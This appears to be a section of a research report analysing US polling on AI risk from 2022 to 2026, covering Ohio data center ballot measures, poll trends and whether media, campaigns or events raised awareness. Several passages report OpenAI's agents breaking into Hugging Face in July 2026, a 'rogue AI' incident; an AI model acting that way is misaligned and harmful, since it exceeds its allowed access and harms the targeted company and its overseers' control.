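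About half of the ballot measures on data centers were in Ohio. In Trenton, Barry Blankenship started a resistance group after developers proposed two projects near his home, and 80% of voters then backed a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. In Perry, 87% of voters approved restrictions, according to unofficial results in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 76% of voters in Urbana and 77% in Hubbard backed outright bans.

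People also had to work to get these questions onto the ballot. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The campaign group Data Center Resistance says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

The towns that voted aren't a random sample, since residents are most likely to organise where someone wants to build. But a national survey of 1,000 adults in August also found that 65% opposed data centers in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by the researchers who ran the survey, breaks down the reasons people gave in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its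 industry.

Only some of that 13% can have been thinking of extinction. One of them wrote that AI should be "proven safe" before large-scale use, which could refer to superintelligence or to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Fear of AI may still have influenced people who talked about water or noise. In the CBS exit poll, voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. People in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the same webinar that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers, but he warned against treating complaints about bills and water as irrational.

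It is harder to show that these feelings changed who won. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of Congress and that political groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after making data centers a central issue. In the August survey, opponents of data centers preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But voters were also angry about prices and the war, and some may have adopted the view of data centers held by a candidate they already supported. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data center in their area but still voted for Republican candidates.

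Trippenbach and his co-authors hoped that anger over everyday harms would lead to rules that also guard against catastrophe, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. They warned that the anger could instead produce only shallow measures. November's votes produced limits on electricity use, temporary bans as short as 180 days and requirements for public approval. None of these would stop a company from training a dangerous model in a data center it already has.

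Projects already permitted or under construction in Ohio will largely go ahead. The coalition Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures to ban large data centers through an amendment to the state constitution. A statewide ban would restrict the growth of AI much more than a vote in one town, though analysts expect some developers to move their projects to other states.

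## Whether media or events raised awareness between 2022 and 2026

By the time Americans voted on data centers in November 2026, they had been hearing about AI for four years, and many had been using it. At least four things may explain why more of them now see it as dangerous: their own experience with capable systems, warnings from experts and company heads, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and campaigns, books and films. The Existential Risk Observatory attributes the latest rise in its series to faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" with heavy media coverage, but presents this as a personal impression.

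To compare these explanations, researchers need answers to the same question from several dates. Our World in Data says such data on AI are rare because most surveys are conducted only once.

### The polls on one timeline

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI could end the human race, first in *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and again in November 2023. MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reported the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reported the next two. YouGov also asks whether AI's effects on society will be negative. Reuters and Ipsos have asked a similar question since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*.

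| Reading | New since the row above | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | Effect on society negative (YouGov) | Effect on society negative (Reuters/Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | ChatGPT | 38% | | | |
| April 2023 | Pause letter | | 46% | | |
| August 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement | 52% | | | |
| November 2023 | British AI summit | | 43% | | |
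| August 2024 | | 51% | | | |
| December 2024 | | | 36% | 34% | |
| March 2025 | | | 37% | 40% | |
| June 2025 | *AI 2027* | 50% | 43% | 47% | |
| April 2026 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; *The AI Doc* | | | 46% | |
| June 2026 | Wave of job cuts linked to AI | 52% | | | |
| August 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | | | | 36% |
| September 2026 | Company heads call for a slowdown | | | | 39% |

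The figures are comparable only within a column. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% called AI bad for society. This can't be compared directly with the Reuters/Ipsos figure of 39% from a month earlier, because about half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or didn't answer, while almost everyone in the October poll chose either good or bad.

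Only the YouGov question about the human race deals with existential risk. The others also pick up worries about jobs, privacy and schools.

### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

Pew's figure rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. The December survey was only two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't have captured much of the chatbot's effect.

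When asked to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5% of Britons chose robots or AI in 2016, and 7% did in February 2022. The share had reached 17% by mid-2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), which came out shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement. No other cause on the list gained support over those 15 months.

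In the six years before ChatGPT, the share of Britons choosing AI rose by only 2 points, although Hollywood kept making films about hostile machines, including a new *Terminator* in 2019. This suggests that films alone don't explain the later rise. The polls don't show whether ChatGPT or the expert warnings contributed more, because both came between the same two polls and most of the famous warnings were a response to ChatGPT and its successor. Britons were also no more likely than before to expect human extinction in their lifetimes, so some may have moved AI up their list of dangers without becoming more afraid overall.

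In an April 2023 poll, YouGov randomly varied the wording of a question about pausing some AI development for six months. Support for a pause was 57% among people whose question didn't mention the pause letter and 61% among those who read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it. About 333 people saw each wording, so the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 points, and the warning may have had no effect. YouGov had also worried that mentioning the letter's "profound risks" earlier in a survey would make people more concerned about extinction. It changed the question order in the second poll, and 46% were concerned both times.

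This shows that a reminder added little, but many respondents may already have heard about the letter. Search data, though, are consistent with a weak response. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the message test by Trippenbach's team, reports that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" rose sharply only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. However, people can hear a warning on the evening news without searching for it online.

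### Concern fell as more people used AI

Concern about the end of the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, a drop of 10 points, give or take about 3. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a similar dip. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. That rise only returned the share to about its 2023 level, so comparing 2025 with 2026 alone would overstate how far the public has turned against AI.

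The dip is evidence against the idea that using AI frightens people, since use was growing throughout. A separate report by Pew Research Center (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since the summer of 2024, and that about a quarter of adults now used chatbots daily. Over the same two years, the share of adults more concerned than excited rose by one percentage point.

Comparisons between users and non-users give mixed results. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of frequent users were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Age could explain this gap, because 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, and young people probably used AI more. In June 2025, 51% of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27% expected it to be bad. A person can expect AI to be good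 for society and still be concerned that it would end humanity.

Even if use caused the whole 26-point gap, growth in use could explain little of the recent change. The share of Americans using AI at least weekly was 32% in June 2025 and 37% in the YouGov poll of April 2026. That five-point increase would raise national concern by about 1.3 points (0.05 × 26). This estimate treats "frequent" and "weekly" users as the same group and ignores how much the systems improved. Polls that only count users don't measure the difference between asking ChatGPT for a poem in 2023 and watching an AI agent do a week of your work in 2026.

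### A rise without an obvious cause

The share of Americans expecting AI to be bad for society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. This is the fastest change in the table, and it doesn't follow any of the events people usually credit. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, after almost half of the rise had happened. Concern about extinction also rose, from 37% in March to 43% in June. Each of those polls had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the increase is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

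One possible cause is Elon Musk's work for Donald Trump's administration in those months. Americans who disliked either man may have become more hostile to the technology they associated with them. No poll in the table tests this. But if AI agents had broken into a company in April 2025, nearly everyone would have said that the break-in changed public opinion.

Answers to the same question stopped changing after June 2025, with 46% giving a negative answer the next April. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* between those polls. Pew's figure rose by 2 points over a slightly longer period that also included the release of the documentary *The AI Doc*. The book and the film may have changed how some people thought about extinction, but they had no clear effect on answers to these broader questions.

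Surveys by Research!America, a group that promotes medical research, show a steadier trend. Respondents choose between saying that AI could improve their lives and saying that it threatens their quality of life through lost jobs, lost privacy or misuse of data. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% to 49% by January 2026, while the share choosing the benefits fell from about 52% to 43%, according to the group's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026).

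The article and its chart date the first reading to 2020, but a note under another chart gives August 2023. ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 could explain part of the rise if the 2020 date is right, but if the August 2023 date is right, the whole rise came after them. Research!America concludes that people see more risk as they learn more about AI, but the question doesn't measure what anyone has learned. The trend can't be due to the Hugging Face break-in, which came six months after the last reading.

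### The break-in and the calls for a slowdown

The pollsters at The Argument had suggested that a crisis could move opinion quickly. Within weeks of their June poll, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Observatory's next survey, in August, recorded its highest awareness yet, but its previous survey was in December, so the rise could have started well before the break-in.

The Reuters/Ipsos series can't isolate the effect of the break-in either. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before the August poll, so the rise from 36% to 39% covers only the period from August to 20 September, which included the calls for a slowdown. The rise is also smaller than its margin of error, which is about 4 points if both polls were the same size. The 39% was the highest figure since the series began in March, but a slow upward drift would also produce a new high.

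Worry about AI had been growing before the summer. CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* reports that 73% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in early June that they were worried about increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023. The software company Intuit had just announced that it would lay off 17% of its staff, partly to focus on AI. Many people could imagine being laid off more easily than being harmed by a rogue agent, so an account of 2026 that mentions only rogue agents is incomplete.

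YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their change alone would add about 5 points to the national figure.

Both sides were exposed to the same break-in and calls for a slowdown, so those events alone can't explain why only one side became more worried. But people hear about events from different outlets and politicians, and Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". The two sides might also have begun to diverge in 2025, long before the break-in. Their divergence is some evidence for the polarisation that campaigners fear, but it doesn't show that campaigns caused it.

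The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Politico poll taken a few days earlier, 17% of voters on each side said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The CBS News poll from the same week found that views of AI didn't closely follow party.

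If the break-in changed people's minds, fear of hacking should have risen more than other fears. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk to jobs and 33% a high risk of human extinction. This ranking is consistent with such an effect, but hacking might also have ranked first in June.

### How many people the campaigns reached

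ControlAI's two sponsored videos had 1.6 million and 1.8 million views, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports 5.8 million YouTube views for the trailer of *The AI Doc*. Even if each of these 9.2 million views came from a different American adult, the videos would have reached only about 3.5% of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States.

The Observatory's measure of awareness rose by 10 points between December 2025 and August 2026, equivalent to about 26 million adults. In its 2023 tests, at most about half of participants newly named AI or moved it up their list immediately after watching or reading something. At that rate, these videos' 9.2 million viewers would include at most 4.6 million newly aware people, or 1.7 points. To account for the whole rise, each of them would have had to make nearly five others aware. The videos' actual contribution must be smaller, because some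 viewers live abroad, watched twice or already worried about AI, and at least one of the sponsored videos dates from before December.

Books reach fewer people still. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the New York Times bestseller list, which ranks books but doesn't include sales figures. Half a million American readers would be a huge success for a book of this kind, but only about 0.2% of adults. Trailer views are also a poor guide to how many people went to see *The AI Doc*.

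These are only the best-known efforts. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include automation as well as extinction. Drew Spartz's video about a chatbot and "murder" had 10 million views, more than the other three combined. Including it brings the upper limit to about 7% of adults, or 3.6 points of awareness at the same generous rate.

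News coverage reached far more people. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had been following the companies' appeals to slow down, according to The Straits Times. That is about 180 million adults, or 20 times the combined audience of the three videos. Some people probably exaggerated how closely they follow the news. Even with so large an audience, the Reuters/Ipsos figure rose by only 3 points, so audience size alone is a poor guide to influence.

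Campaigners can reasonably argue that audience size doesn't measure their main effect. A book read by 50 journalists and senators may shape what millions of people hear. Campaign groups also organised both the pause letter and the 2023 extinction statement, which are usually counted as experts speaking out.

### Why the causes don't add up

The four explanations are not independent. More capable AI gives people something to use, experts a reason to speak out and campaigners material, and it makes break-ins possible. Reporters covered the Hugging Face break-in, experts cited it, and campaigners put it in their scripts. Someone who heard about the break-in from a YouTube video could count as evidence for at least two explanations.

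Earlier media may also have affected how people understood the break-in. Someone who knows *The Terminator* or has read about superintelligence may see agents breaking into a company as a warning of something worse, while someone who has never considered that AI could escape human control may see it as ordinary computer crime. Trippenbach and his co-authors say that films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* helped people imagine a loss of control but also made the danger seem unreal. Participants in the Engagious focus groups compared the break-in with films, but only after a script had mentioned Hollywood.

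If this is right, it makes no sense to divide the rise in awareness between media and events. Suppose 40% of people had come across the argument about AI risk before the break-in, and the break-in led 20% of them, but only 5% of everyone else, to start naming AI as a cause of extinction. Awareness would rise by 11 points (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5). It wouldn't have risen at all without the break-in, and it would have risen by 5 points without the earlier media. The break-in was therefore necessary for all 11 points and the media for 6 of them, which adds up to 17 points, more than the whole rise.

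This defence of films and campaigns is plausible, but it is easy to fit to any result. If awareness rises after a film, the film is credited with the rise, and if awareness rises only after an event years later, the film is credited with preparing people for the event. The theory is of little use unless it predicts that people who had met the idea before an event changed their minds more than similar people who hadn't. This is nearly impossible to check for science fiction, because almost everyone has heard of killer robots. It would be much easier to check for a book or documentary that only a few per cent of people have read or seen.

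### Data that would separate the explanations

A panel that questions the same people before and after an event would be the most useful source. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) already has one. In June and July 2026, 39% of its respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 18% expected a positive one. Asking the same people again would show who had changed their minds since the summer. The researchers would also need to ask about extinction, how often people use AI, and whether they had heard of the break-in or seen *The AI Doc*. Asking about the film before an event would be best, since frightened people may seek out such films afterwards.

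Researchers may be able to test this more cheaply with existing surveys. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. Hugging Face disclosed the attack during that period, so researchers could compare people who answered before 16 July with those who answered later. If each group contained half the sample, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more after weighting. People who answer a survey late may differ from those who answer early, so researchers would also have to check that the groups were similar in age, politics and use of AI. Many people hadn't heard of the attack by August, which would make any immediate effect look small.

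Campaign groups are best placed to test their own influence because they decide where to spend their money. ControlAI could randomly divide American cities into two groups, advertise its videos in only one, and pay an independent pollster to ask the Observatory's open question in both groups, before the campaign and three months later. National news would reach both groups, so any extra rise in awareness in the cities with advertising would be due to the campaign. A few thousand respondents in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 3 or 4 points if opinion didn't vary much from city to city. A campaign that reached only 1% of residents could not produce a difference that large.
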